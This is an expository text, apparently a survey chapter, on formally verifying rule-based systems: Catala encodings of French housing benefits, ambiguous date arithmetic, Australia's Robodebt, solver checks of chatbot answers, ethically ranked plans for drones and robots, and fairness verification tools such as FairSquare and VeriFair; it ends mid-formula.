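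They also found choices that programmers had probably made without anyone treating them as legal decisions. For example, the application form asks for a child's date of conception, which is medical information, probably because having that date simplifies the calculation. *Rules, Computation and Politics*, an article on the same investigation, sorts these choices into imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization".

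CUTECat later checked the rental part of the housing program more systematically. It generated 186,390 test cases in 6 hours and 37 minutes and found one conflict, which affects people who share a bedroom with roommates. One rule covers tenants who share a flat and another covers those who rent a single bedroom, and neither takes priority. Merigoux had already found this conflict by hand and asked the authorities about it. They considered the case unlikely and did not say which rule applies.

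The many tests found only one conflict, which was already known, but the program was mature and implemented a law already in force. To see whether CUTECat would find other errors, Goutagny and colleagues planted 20 faults in a restricted version of the program. CUTECat found all 20, in an average of 0.55 seconds each. However, all the planted faults were of kinds that cause conflicts or gaps, such as a duplicated or missing exception. A wrong amount, like the €459 in the ministerial order, would not have caused a conflict or a gap.

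To find errors in the computed amounts, someone has to know what the correct amounts are. CUTECat helps a little by choosing round numbers where possible, so that a lawyer can redo the calculation by hand. In the restricted version, 87% of its 17,435 test cases used multiples of €100. But if a lawyer needed five minutes per case, checking all 186,390 cases in the full version would take nearly ten years of full-time work. Some of the cases also describe impossible situations, such as a household in an overseas territory assigned to a housing zone that does not exist there.

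The results do not prove that the housing rules have no other conflicts. CUTECat handles some operations on lists and dates only by running them on particular values, so it can miss cases that depend on those operations. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko used F*, a program for writing and checking proofs, to show that translating Catala's exceptions into ordinary code preserves a program's results. But the proof does not cover the compiler's separate version of this translation, about 100 lines long, which the team compared with the proved version by reading the two side by side.

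### Ambiguous dates

Dates cause trouble because months and years vary in length. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux, 2024) gives the example of adding two years to 29 February 2004. A standard Java library returns 28 February 2006, and a common command-line tool returns 1 March. The result can also depend on how additions are grouped. If a program rounds invalid dates down to the last valid day, adding one month to 31 March and then another month gives 30 May, but adding two months at once gives 31 May.

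Whether to round a date up or down is a legal question, and the rule varies between laws or is left unspecified. A programmer who picks a date library may therefore make a legal decision without noticing. Catala now stops with an error when a date needs rounding, unless the programmer has specified a direction, ideally with a legal reason.

Rounding an ambiguous date often makes no difference, so stopping at every one would be excessive. If a deadline is 15 March, it doesn't matter whether an earlier step gave 28 February or 1 March. Monat and colleagues therefore check whether rounding every date up gives the same result as rounding every date down. Like individual fairness, this property compares two runs of a program. Their tool tracks the possible ranges of days, months and years, and the relations between them. It is designed to be sound but is incomplete, so it may warn about a harmless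 calculation.

One warning concerned a housing rule that adds two years to a date of birth, moves to the first day of the resulting month, and checks whether today's date is earlier. Because 2022 has no 29 February, the addition gives either 28 February or 1 March 2022 for someone born on 29 February 2020. The cut-off is then either 1 February or 1 March, which changes the outcome for the whole of February.

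The tool automatically found two ambiguous calculations in the housing program. After the researchers extracted some durations by hand, it found 16 more. Ten of these could arise only for dates before 2023, and the tool proved them safe once the researchers excluded those dates. For social benefits, Monat and colleagues suggest calculating the result both ways and giving the claimant the better one.

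### Explaining a decision to a claimant

When the rules are available in this form, nobody needs a surrogate model to find out how the program decides. A surrogate would approximate rules that people can already read, and its errors could all fall on one small group, as with the bank's loan rule.

Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Interview with Denis Merigoux and Liane Huttner on the CATALA project* uses "fidelity" to mean that a program accurately implements the law. Even a perfect surrogate of OpenFisca would have lacked fidelity in this sense, because it would have copied the error about the income cap. But a surrogate fitted to an agency's decisions could be useful when the agency keeps its software secret. Differences between the surrogate and a program written from the law might show where the agency departs from the law, although errors in the claimants' data could also cause them.

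For a single decision, Catala can produce an execution trace, a log of the steps in the calculation with a reference to the legal text behind each rule it applied. A trace for the invented benefit would show that the tenant rents a single room, that Article 2 therefore replaced Article 1, and that the result was €120. Unlike a local surrogate, the trace is an exact record of the calculation. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko built it for debugging and did not test it with claimants, though they expect developers could easily extend it into a full legal explanation.

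A claimant may need more than the trace. It does not directly show what would have changed the result, though a solver could work this out from the program. It also takes the facts as given. If the office has mistakenly recorded a tenant's flat as a single room, the trace will show the rules applied correctly, but the amount will be wrong. The tenant can at least see the recorded fact in the trace and contest it. For a complicated benefit, the full trace could run to hundreds of steps, and someone would have to select the important ones. The legal requirements for what an explanation must contain are discussed later, with the case of a refused phone contract in Austria.

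### Robodebt and unlawful specifications

The main objection to this approach is that a program can match its specification perfectly while the specification is unlawful. Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known example. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared what benefit recipients had reported earning with their annual income in tax records. Where the figures didn't match and the recipient didn't supply other evidence, the system spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and recalculated the benefit, even though entitlement depended on what the person earned in each fortnight.

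Suppose a simplified benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims $500 for each of the remaining 13 fortnights. Averaging her earnings over the year gives $1,000 a fortnight, which would entitle her to only $50. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of $450 for each of the 13 fortnights and issues a debt of $5,850, although she owes nothing.

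A verifier could have proved that such a program correctly implements averaging and, since averaging gives a definite answer for everyone, that it has no conflicts or gaps. The annual income might be accurate too. The proof would fail only if someone had specified that each payment must depend on income in the same fortnight. The woman in the example would then be a counterexample.

The usual reply is that formalisation lets lawyers review a rule. In a Catala file, the programmer would have had to put the averaging code under an article of the Social Security Act, and no article authorised averaging as proof of a debt. A lawyer reading the file could have noticed the division by 26 under an article about fortnightly income.

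The history of Australia's Robodebt scheme suggests that detecting the legal problem would not have been enough to stop it. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that debts based on averaged income might not be consistent with the legislation. The government went ahead anyway, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme described in its 2023 report. The government stopped using averaging only in November 2019, shortly before it conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was invalid. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

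Publishing the formal rules might have made more difference. In 2017, members of an administrative tribunal rejected averaged debts as unlawful, but the tribunal did not publish those decisions and the government did not appeal, so other recipients didn't learn of them. If the program had been public, legal aid lawyers could have seen that every averaged debt had the same flaw. Publication depends on political and legal arrangements, which no programming language can guarantee.

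Even willing reviewers may struggle to check the code. In France, Merigoux and colleagues found that the ministries overseeing the housing benefit agency had no access to its source code and lacked the expertise to inspect it. If the agency reported that it could not implement a regulation, the ministries rewrote it. In the 2021 study, Merigoux and colleagues showed 18 law students Catala code in which they had deliberately written ≥ where the law required ≤. After a question-and-answer session, seven students felt able to certify that the code matched the law, but only two of the seven had spotted the error. The researchers call this very encouraging, since the students had no programming experience and were reading unfamiliar US tax law. Still, a public agency could not rely on reviewers who miss a reversed comparison so often.

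### Checking a language model's answers against the rules

A claimant might ask a chatbot about eligibility instead of reading the rules. The chatbot may give a fluent but wrong answer, so some systems check each answer against a formal version of the policy. Amazon offers one such service, called Automated Reasoning checks. *VERAFI* (2025) describes how a language model first translates a policy document into rules that an SMT solver can process, each with a plain-language version. To check an answer, a system must also translate the question and the answer into logic.

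Let Π be the rules, F the facts in the question, and C the claim in the answer. The solver then has two combinations to test:

- If Π, F and "not C" cannot all be true, the claim follows from the rules and the facts.
- If Π, F and C cannot all be true, the claim contradicts them.

If both combinations are possible, the question leaves out a relevant fact, such as the tenant's income. Suppose a tenant with three children and a whole flat asks about the invented benefit, and the chatbot answers €200. The rules give €260, so the solver rejects the answer.

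If neither combination is possible, the rules and facts contradict each other. This happens for the family with three children in a single room if the rules state both amounts as ordinary logical implications. A checker that tested only the first combination would then accept €120, €260 or any other amount, because anything follows from a contradiction. Anyone relying on such a checker therefore needs to search the policy for conflicts first.

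When a claim passes, the solver has proved that it follows from the formal rules and the extracted facts. This guarantee covers one answer, whereas the statistical certificates discussed later bound how often a language model gives biased responses. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that checks AI agents' actions against a policy before they take effect, and states that its guarantees are likewise relative to the formal specification and trusted inputs.

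Translation errors can occur in the policy, the question or the answer. Suppose a woman with one child writes that she shares a flat with her sister, who has two children. The chatbot counts three children and tells her she will receive €260. If the translator makes the same mistake, the solver will confirm that answer. Another translator might turn "three or more children" into "more than three". The solver would still reach the right verdict for a family with five children, so nobody would notice the error until a family with exactly three applied. *LEANGUARD* cites research on detecting translation errors that leave the solver's verdict unchanged.

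Research in 2025 and 2026 has concentrated on these translations. *SymDiag* (2026) translates a language model's reasoning into logic by two routes and flags the steps where the results are incompatible. This helps separate mistakes in the reasoning from mistakes in the translation, but it won't flag a mistake that both routes make. *Law And Order* (2026) translates the rules themselves, using a language model to write the logic for each cell of a tax form. The system then runs the logic on test cases with known values for every cell and corrects it. This could have caught the €459 if a test case had used that amount and its expected value had come from a correct source.

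Some eligibility questions depend on the order of events. Pham, Tran and Bui (2025), in *Formal Reasoning for Intelligent QA Systems*, studied questions about university procedures, where a student may have to complete one step before starting another. They translated the questions into formal properties and used model checking to test whether a model of the procedure satisfied them. They report that this made the question-answering system's reasoning more faithful. The result depends on whether the model represents the procedure accurately.

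Translating statutes automatically is harder to evaluate. *Closing the Loop* cites an experiment by Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala. Of the code it produced, 88.8% was syntactically valid, meaning it followed Catala's grammar. Newer models can probably do better, but valid code may still implement the wrong rule.

To find such errors, researchers need something to compare the code with. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) points out that earlier projects mostly used the administration's own code, a calculator or the formal rules, any of which may contain the same misreading. It instead takes formal rules for which Korean firms count as small or medium-sized and compares them with independent records of real outcomes. Such records can expose a misreading that the program and its usual reference share,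 but they must come from a source that applied the law correctly. In Australia, records of the debts the government claimed would have agreed with the averaging program.

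## An unmanned aircraft that ranks its options by ethical rules

An aircraft whose brakes have failed can't wait for more information, as a benefits office can when its rules conflict, and every manoeuvre open to it may harm someone or something. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that controls an unmanned aircraft and picks the least bad plan in such a situation. The team used model checking to prove that the program's choices in one emergency follow its ranking of harms. The program was a prototype for a hypothetical aircraft, and the team based its emergency scenarios on discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot.

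### Plans and the rules they would break

The program is a belief-desire-intention agent, a common design for software that makes high-level decisions. Its beliefs are statements in memory, such as "the brakes have failed", and may be false. Its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently working on. A programmer supplies plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. For example, when a collision threatens (the trigger) and the aircraft is in its avoidance phase (the condition), the steps are to request a route to the right, follow it, and wait to see whether the danger has passed. The program repeatedly reads its sensors, updates its beliefs, selects a plan whose condition holds, and carries out the next step.

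The ordinary plans follow the Rules of the Air, and the authors assume these plans have already been verified. Ethical reasoning starts when no plan applies or when a plan the aircraft tried has failed. The program then calls a separate planner, which returns new plans, each with a list of the principles it might violate. An ethical policy ranks each principle for the current phase of flight, with higher numbers for worse violations.

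The program compares two plans by their worst violations and prefers the plan whose worst violation has the lower rank. If the ranks are equal, it prefers the plan with fewer violations at the highest rank where the plans differ.

| Emergency | Plans, with the ranks of the principles they risk violating | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes fail on the runway | turn left into the runway lights (2, 1); turn right towards a member of staff (3, 1); continue towards a manned aircraft (4) | turn left |
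| Another aircraft keeps approaching after a right turn | turn left (2); return to base (4); emergency landing (4, 3, 2) | turn left, then return to base if that fails |
| Fuel runs low | land on an empty public road (4, 2); in a field with power lines (4, 3, 2, 1); in a field with people (5, 2) | land on the road |

Counting violations would not be enough. With failed brakes, continuing straight risks violating only one principle, but it is the most serious one. When fuel is low, the road and the field with power lines tie at rank 4 because landing on either could damage critical infrastructure. The field is the worse option because the aircraft might also hit objects on the ground, which is a rank 3 violation.

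The comparison ignores how likely a violation is and how much harm it would do. A plan either risks violating a principle or doesn't, so a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a person counts as worse than the near-certain destruction of a power line.

### Checking every run

A model checker explores every state that a system can reach, whereas an ordinary test runs the program once, with one sequence of sensor readings. Usually an engineer builds a simplified model of the system for the checker. A program model checker instead runs the program itself, which removes the risk that the model and the program differ. Dennis and colleagues used a program model checker called Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF).

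Whenever the program needs outside information, AJPF supplies one possible answer and follows the run until it ends or reaches a state it has already examined. It then goes back to the last point where another answer was possible and tries that one. For example, after the aircraft turns right to avoid the intruder, AJPF first supplies the reading "intruder gone" and follows the program as it resumes its cruise. It then returns to the same moment, supplies "intruder still approaching", and follows the program into the choice between the three emergency plans, where the next reading creates another branch. Because AJPF doesn't explore a state twice, it can cover runs of unlimited length if the number of states is finite.

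For the intruder emergency, the team checked four properties of the form

□(B concern(φ) → B others_violate(L)).

Here □ means "always" and B means "the program believes". The statement concern(φ) is true when the selected plan would violate principle φ, and others_violate(L) is true when every untried plan would violate at least one principle in the list L. For each φ, the list contains φ and the principles that come after it in the policy. The formulas mean that the program selects a plan that violates a principle only if it believes every untried plan is at least as bad in this respect. AJPF proved all four properties, exploring 54 states and taking 21 to 25 seconds for each.

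These four formulas do not quite guarantee the best choice. Suppose the left turn has failed and the program wrongly prefers the emergency landing (4, 3, 2) to returning to base (4). All four formulas would still be true, because the rejected plan also violates the principle of rank 4. The authors note that similar properties can show that the program always picks the most ethical option. They also had to add beliefs to the program only so that AJPF could check the formulas. They call this undesirable because beliefs can affect how a program runs.

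### Robots guarding a hole

A related experiment shows how much of a system's behaviour a proved property can leave undetermined. Alan Winfield and colleagues programmed a small robot to predict the consequences of its possible actions and to block the path of a "human", played by another robot, that was heading for a hole. It succeeded every time with one human, but with two it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

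In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rebuilt the robot's decision-making part so that AJPF could check it, and replaced the physical arena with a five-by-five grid. AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that nobody ever falls into the hole, because that is false. It did prove, for each human, that if the robot believes the human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to them, the human never falls in.

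A second tool calculated that the first human never falls into the hole and the second falls in with a probability of 0.71875. The robot's first move always took it to the far corner of the grid, which left the hole between it and the second human, so it had no safe path when that human needed help. This result is consistent with the proof, but someone who read only the conditional property might think both humans were safe.

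The team then checked the decision-making part without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, such as "human in the hole" or "robot in a collision", which makes 16⁴ = 65,536 cases. The team used AJPF to prove that if the selected action would put a human in the hole, so would the other three. This result holds whatever the shape of the arena, but it depends on the robot's predictions about each action.

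In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues applied the method to humanoid robots that followed a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, with human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own safety third. When the robot had two plans to choose from, AJPF explored 1,192 states and proved each law in under a minute. With three plans, the team gave up after a week. The cause was state explosion, the rapid growth in the number of states as a system gets larger, which is the main practical limit on model checking.

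Part of the problem was that AJPF tested impossible inputs, in which plan 1 was safer than plan 2, plan 2 safer than plan 3, and plan 3 safer than plan 1. With no best plan, the program selected nothing, and AJPF reported a counterexample that could never occur with real distances. Once the researchers ruled out these circular rankings, AJPF proved the properties for three plans. Each proof still took between 64 and 76 hours and covered 1,708,076 states, more than 1,400 times as many as with two plans.

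### What the checker takes as given

AJPF can check these programs because they make decisions using a few separate statements and explicit rules. It can go through every combination of "brakes failed", "person on the right" and "manned aircraft ahead", but not every image that a camera might record. Luckcuck (2020) explains in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that engineers often use machine learning for tasks that are hard to describe in logical rules, such as recognising objects, and that the results are much harder to inspect and verify. Also, nobody has a precise definition of which images show a person in a field, so it is unclear what a proof of correct recognition would have to prove. Researchers can check narrower properties, such as whether two images that look identical to people get different labels, though rarely for networks as large as those in use.

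Prediction causes similar problems, because a planner can't label a landing plan "risks hitting people" without locating the people and predicting how they and the aircraft will move. The 2013 prototype avoided these problems because it used a stand-in planner that returned fixed plans and labels for each emergency.

Suppose that an aircraft low on fuel has a fourth option, a field where children are playing but its camera detects no one. The planner lists no violations for this field, so the aircraft lands there. Every property that AJPF proved still holds, because the properties concern the program's beliefs. The abstract of the later journal version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), includes the condition that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

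The "ethical governor", generally considered the first program of this kind, has the same dependence. Ronald Arkin and colleagues designed it to veto unlawful attacks by autonomous weapons, and they described the weapon's ability to tell targets apart "despite the fog of war" as a major assumption. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) quotes this and proposes that separate components assess safety, privacy and other ethical features, while a central arbiter applies the rules to their findings. Engineers could then verify the arbiter by proof and gather other evidence about the accuracy of each assessment. This would make clear which parts of the system the proof doesn't cover, although the labels could still be wrong.

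Luckcuck recommends two further protections. Designers should keep learned components from controlling the machine directly, so that other software can stop a mistake before it causes harm. They should also monitor the system in use, because conditions may differ from those assumed in the proof.

### Formal Raising

A checkable policy can also classify actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden instead of ranking violations, as Ghosh and Smith (2025) do in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*. Other researchers have applied this approach to the COMPAS risk score, discussed later. Rankings remain attractive, though, because they still give an answer when every option breaks a rule.

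In 2026, Drechsler and Plump proposed using rankings during an AI model's training. They build on "model raising", the idea that a language model should learn values from the start of training instead of afterwards. In their version, Formal Raising, people write some of these values as properties that a program can check. The results of these checks could then become training examples, feedback, or questions for a human teacher. So far they have implemented only the program that compares actions, and the connection to training is still a proposal.

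Each property Pᵢ has a priority πᵢ and a flag that marks whether it is a hard rule. The violation predicate vᵢ(a) is the yes-or-no test described earlier, with 1 for a violation. The number of violations at priority level Π is

V_Π(a) = Σ vᵢ(a), summed over all i with πᵢ = Π.

The program compares two actions in three steps:

1. If only one of them violates a hard rule, the other wins.
2. Otherwise, the program finds the highest priority level at which the numbers of violations differ, and the action with fewer violations there wins.
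3. If the numbers are equal at every level, the program reports a tie.

Only the order of the priorities matters, not the size of the gap between them, so any number of violations at level 50 is better than a single violation at level 100.

One of the paper's examples concerns an attacker who asks where someone is. The last row of this table is an addition:

| Action | Protection of life (100) | Truthfulness (50) |
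|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | violated | satisfied |
| Give a false location | satisfied | violated |
| Refuse to answer | satisfied | satisfied |

The highest level at which the two original actions differ is 100, so the program ranks the lie above the other action. The exception for lies that save lives follows from the priorities and isn't written into any rule. The program can still report that the chosen action violates truthfulness.

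Refusing to answer is better than both other options if it would protect the person just as well. But the program can choose to refuse only if another component has put that option on the list, and the aircraft has the same limitation. A proof that the aircraft picks the best plan on its list doesn't cover plans the planner missed. Bremner and colleagues partly address this by having their robot generate new plans whenever all the existing ones would leave a human in danger.

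Reporting a tie is more honest than picking a winner arbitrarily, and a person can then decide or add a property that separates the options. But the yes-or-no predicates produce ties that most people would not accept. If one action endangers one person and another endangers a hundred, both violate "protection of life" once, and the program ranks them equally.

### A hard rule that outranks life

In the paper's sample program, protection of life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, non-discrimination 80, autonomy 70, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. Only non-discrimination is a hard rule. Because the program checks hard rules first, an action that endangers someone's life without discriminating ranks above one that discriminates but endangers nobody.

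Suppose the standard dose of a medicine is dangerous for women. A hospital system can give everyone the standard dose or give women a lower one, and someone has labelled the second option discriminatory because it depends on sex. The program therefore chooses the standard dose for everyone. One could argue that a dose based on medical need isn't discrimination and change the label. The program would then choose the lower dose for women, but the person who assigned the label would have made the ethical decision.

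Drechsler and Plump explain the hard rule with a milder case, in which discrimination would avoid a minor inconvenience. The hard rule isn't needed there, since non-discrimination has priority 80 and would take precedence anyway. The rule can change the result only when discriminating would protect life or prevent serious harm, the two properties with higher priorities.

The sample program is small enough to check this exhaustively. Six properties allow 2⁶ = 64 patterns of violations, and so 2,016 pairs of different patterns. Making non-discrimination a hard constraint changes which action the program chooses in 384 of these pairs. In 256 of those 384, the program rejects an action that endangers nobody's life and chooses one that endangers someone's.

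The paper presents its priorities as an illustration, and making protection of life a hard rule too would remove the consequence. Both doses would then violate a hard rule, the comparison would move on to the priorities, and the lower dose would win. The example shows how verification can help people while they are still writing a policy. They could use a solver to try to prove that "an action that endangers life never beats one that doesn't", and the counterexample would show them what they had overlooked.

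### Following a policy and acting ethically

All these proofs take a policy as given and show that a program follows it. One objection is that following a policy does not make a program ethical. A program with a terrible policy could pass the same check, just as a program can correctly implement an unlawful benefit rule.

In the text of the 2013 paper, damaging the unmanned aircraft has rank 1 and hitting a manned aircraft has rank 4. The program listing for the same emergency reverses these ranks, probably because of a printing error. With the listing's ranks, the program would continue straight towards the manned aircraft. A check that took its ranks from the program would still find that the program had followed its policy.

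The researchers largely accept the point. In the 2013 paper, they write that people outside the system choose the ethical concerns and the policy, and that the agent chooses only its actions. They aimed to provide evidence for regulators who certify aircraft. Society assumes that a human pilot will break the Rules of the Air to save a life, although nobody can verify this in advance. A written policy makes it possible to check whether a machine would do the same. Bremner and colleagues argue that nobody can prove a robot always does the right thing in an unpredictable world, but that one can prove it acts "for the right reasons", although the policy determines which reasons count as right.

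*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* presents a more ambitious response, the scenario tests described earlier. The researchers checked every combination of four possible landing sites and confirmed that the aircraft would land on a public road only if no empty field was available.

The paper's smart home example shows why such checks are necessary even when everyone has approved the rules. The developers used the principle of double effect, which allows an action with good and bad effects only under certain conditions. One condition is that the bad effect must not be the means to the good one. They gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. But in a fire at night, people need light to find their way out. This made a slightly bad effect the means to safety, so the system would not evacuate the house. Every line of the model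 looked reasonable, and the researchers argue that many people would have approved it. The developers couldn't agree on how to fix it. They now lean towards treating electricity use as a side effect of the lights, which would permit the evacuation.

Scenario checks can find mistakes like this one, but only in situations that someone has thought of. They can't settle cases where people disagree about the right answer. For those cases, Drechsler and Plump offer the more modest benefit of letting two institutions with different priorities use the same program and see exactly where their decisions differ.

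### Transparency without a surrogate

As with benefit rules written in Catala, people can read the aircraft's policy directly and don't need a surrogate. Before a flight, a regulator can see that the policy ranks hitting a person as worse than damaging a runway light. Afterwards, an investigator can explain that the aircraft turned left because turning right risked hitting a member of staff and continuing risked hitting a manned aircraft. Like a Catala trace, this explanation uses the same rules that produced the decision.

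The robots built by Bremner and colleagues also kept a log, like an aircraft's flight recorder, of their beliefs, the options they considered, the results of each comparison and the rule they applied. An earlier version combined all the relevant distances into a single score, which the team found harder to explain and verify. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) also suggests translating the verified properties into ordinary language, so that people without training in logic can judge whether they match the requirements.

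Readers can also find inconsistencies in a written policy. In the 2013 paper's general policy, damaging the aircraft is worse than damaging property, but in the brake emergency, damaging airport equipment is worse than damaging the aircraft. The inconsistency doesn't affect the choice here, because turning left risks both, but someone should decide which order is right before it affects the choice in another emergency.

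The smart home's rules were readable too, but its developers didn't foresee their effect in a fire at night. Investigators also can't learn from a policy why a camera reported an occupied field as empty. If a neural network made that mistake, they might need a surrogate model to study the network, even though they could read every rule the aircraft then followed.

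## A hiring rule and the fairness of its outcomes across groups

The proofs about the unmanned aircraft gave every combination of beliefs the same weight, however rarely it might occur. Group fairness depends on rates, so a proof of it also has to account for how often each kind of applicant appears. *FairSquare* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) presents a tool that does this and explains it with a small hiring program that Albarghouthi and colleagues first used in 2016.

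### A program that decides and a program that generates applicants

The hiring program reads an applicant's years of experience and the rank of their college, where 1 is best. It hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone else whose years of experience exceed the college's rank minus 5. A graduate of the 12th-ranked college therefore needs more than seven years. The program never reads the applicant's ethnicity.

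The population model is a second program, which generates applicants at random. It draws years of experience from a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, and college rank from a normal distribution with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 10. It also draws a number for ethnicity, which puts about 16% of applicants in a protected minority, and adds 5 to their college rank. The model is only an illustration, and about 2% of its applicants have negative years of experience.

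The requirement is that

Pr[hired | minority] / Pr[hired | not minority] > 0.9.

To check the hiring rule for fairness, FairSquare joins the two programs, so that the applicants generated by the population model become the inputs of the hiring rule. Three random numbers determine each applicant and the hiring decision, so each possible applicant is a point in a three-dimensional space. The minority applicants who get the job form a region of that space. The probability of generating such an applicant is the region's volume, with more weight on the parts where the population model puts more people.

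The normal distributions in this example allow the hiring rates to be calculated directly. The program hires about 9.0% of minority applicants and 18.6% of the others, a ratio of 0.48, so it falls well short of the fairness requirement. Most programs can't be checked this way, because their regions have awkward shapes and the integrals have no closed-form solution.

### Bounding a probability with boxes

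A box is a region with a fixed lower and upper limit for each variable, and its probability is easy to compute. When the variables are independent, it is the product of the probabilities that each variable falls between its limits. FairSquare fills the awkward region with boxes:

1. An SMT solver finds a box in which the program hires every applicant.
2. FairSquare adds the box's probability to a running total, which can never exceed the true hiring probability.
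3. It adds a constraint that stops later boxes from overlapping this one.
4. It does the same for applicants whom the program refuses. One minus that total is an upper bound on the hiring probability.
5. It stops when the bounds place the whole ratio on one side of the threshold.

The method works by hand if one cuts the colleges into strips five ranks wide. In the strip from 10 to 15, everyone with more than 10 years' experience gets the job, and nobody with 5 years or less does. Among non-minority applicants, 9.2% come from this strip and half of those have more than 10 years, so the first box adds 4.6 percentage points to the lower bound. Applicants with between 5 and 10 years fall in neither box and remain undecided. Narrower strips leave fewer of them:

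| Width of strips | Minority hired | Others hired | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ranks | 6.0–13.4% | 13.4–25.3% | 0.24–1.00 |
| 2.5 ranks | 7.4–11.0% | 15.8–21.8% | 0.34–0.70 |
| Exact value | 9.0% | 18.6% | 0.48 |

The wider strips don't determine whether the requirement holds, but the narrower ones prove that the ratio is at most 0.70. This refutes the requirement, even though the exact ratio is unknown.

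FairSquare's boxes can have any size, so the solver might keep returning single points, which have zero probability and would never move the bounds. FairSquare therefore replaces each bell curve with a rough five-step approximation and searches for boxes that have high probability under it, lowering the threshold when no more boxes meet it. The approximation only guides the search, and the probabilities in the bounds come from the real distributions, so a poor approximation slows the tool but doesn't make its bounds wrong. Anyone can check the result by confirming that the boxes lie where they should and adding up their probabilities again.

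The paper attributes the unfairness to the weight on college rank. Its repaired program multiplies experience by five before subtracting the rank, and FairSquare proves that the ratio then exceeds 0.9. A direct calculation gives 0.95. The ratio is this high because the new program hires most applicants in both groups, 87% of non-minority applicants and 82% of minority applicants. An employer with a limited number of jobs would have to raise the cut-off. Raising it from −5 to 50 brings the rate for non-minority applicants back to about 19%, but the minority rate drops to about 14%, and the ratio of 0.72 fails the fairness requirement again.

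The ratio also does not measure refusals. Minority applicants were 12% more likely than others to be turned down under the original program, and are about a third more likely under the repaired one.

### Thirty-nine verification problems

*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the FairSquare paper, tests programs trained on US census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The authors imagine an employer using these programs to set salaries, and check whether women would get the high salary at more than 85% of the rate for men. They trained four decision trees, four linear classifiers and three very small neural networks, and added two variants that favour women. They checked each of the 13 programs against three population models, for a total of 39 problems.

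FairSquare settled 32 of them within its limit of 900 seconds for each of two stages, proving 21 fair and 11 unfair. The quickest took about 2 seconds and the slowest, a tree with 44 conditions, took nearly 12 minutes. Some of the unsettled cases were still far from resolved. For the largest linear classifier under the simplest population model, the tool had narrowed the ratio only to between 0.02 and 35.3.

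In that simplest model, all attributes are independent, so a person's sex is unrelated to their job, hours or education. Every program on which FairSquare reached a verdict under this model passed. The other two models include correlations from the census data, and three of the four ordinary decision trees failed under them, although none of the four uses the applicant's sex. One variant does use sex, changing a low-salary decision to a high one 15% of the time for women. It passed under all three models, but accuracy on the training data fell from 79% to 76%. Removing a protected attribute from a program is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for passing this kind of test.

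### Sampling applicants

A simpler way to estimate a hiring rate is to generate many applicants and count how many are hired, but the sample may be unrepresentative by chance. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VeriFair, a tool that keeps the probability of a wrong answer below a chosen limit Δ, which can be as low as one in ten billion.

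VeriFair doesn't know in advance how many applicants it will need, so it checks its estimates after every draw. As with the monitors in the first section, its error margin therefore has to hold for all draws together, which makes it wider than for a fixed sample. After n draws, the margin around an estimated rate is

ε = √( [0.6 ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9) ln(24/δ)] / n ),

where δ is the allowed probability of error for that rate. With two rates to estimate, δ is Δ/2.

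For the original hiring program, the margin has to shrink to about 4 percentage points before the ratio is certain to be below 0.9. With Δ at one in ten billion, this takes about 11,000 applicants from each group. Allowing a 5% chance of error would reduce the number only to about 4,000. The number grows slowly as the allowed chance of error shrinks, because δ appears inside a logarithm.

Verification takes much longer when the ratio is close to the threshold. Bastani and colleagues tested whether a neural network that recognises drawings of dogs works as well for drawings from outside the United States as for American ones. The true ratio was about 0.59. With a threshold of 0.85, VeriFair took about ten minutes to find the network unfair. With a threshold of 0.60 it took 84 hours, and with 0.59 it had not finished after 96 hours. If the ratio equals the threshold exactly, VeriFair never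 stops sampling, and FairSquare never finishes either.

VeriFair settled all 39 of the FairSquare problems in less than 200 seconds each. It only needs to run the program, so the program's internal complexity hardly matters. In an experiment on drawings, the network being checked and the network that generated the drawings had about 16 million parameters between them, while the largest network in the FairSquare problems had 37 parameters. The generating network served as the population model and was trained to imitate people's drawings. It may imitate Americans' drawings better than everyone else's, and the one-in-ten-billion limit on the chance of a wrong verdict doesn't cover that possibility.

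### Stochastic satisfiability

*Justicia* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2020) translates the classifier into a logical formula with true-or-false variables. An ordinary satisfiability solver checks whether some assignment of values makes a formula true. In stochastic satisfiability, some variables are true with given probabilities, and the solver computes the probability that the formula is true.

Their example is a decision tree for health insurance. A fit applicant needs an income of at least 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an unfit one needs at least 0.69. If F means "fit", I means "income at least 0.29" and J means "income at least 0.69", then the approval rate is

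Pr[F] × Pr[I] + (1 − Pr[F]) × Pr[J].

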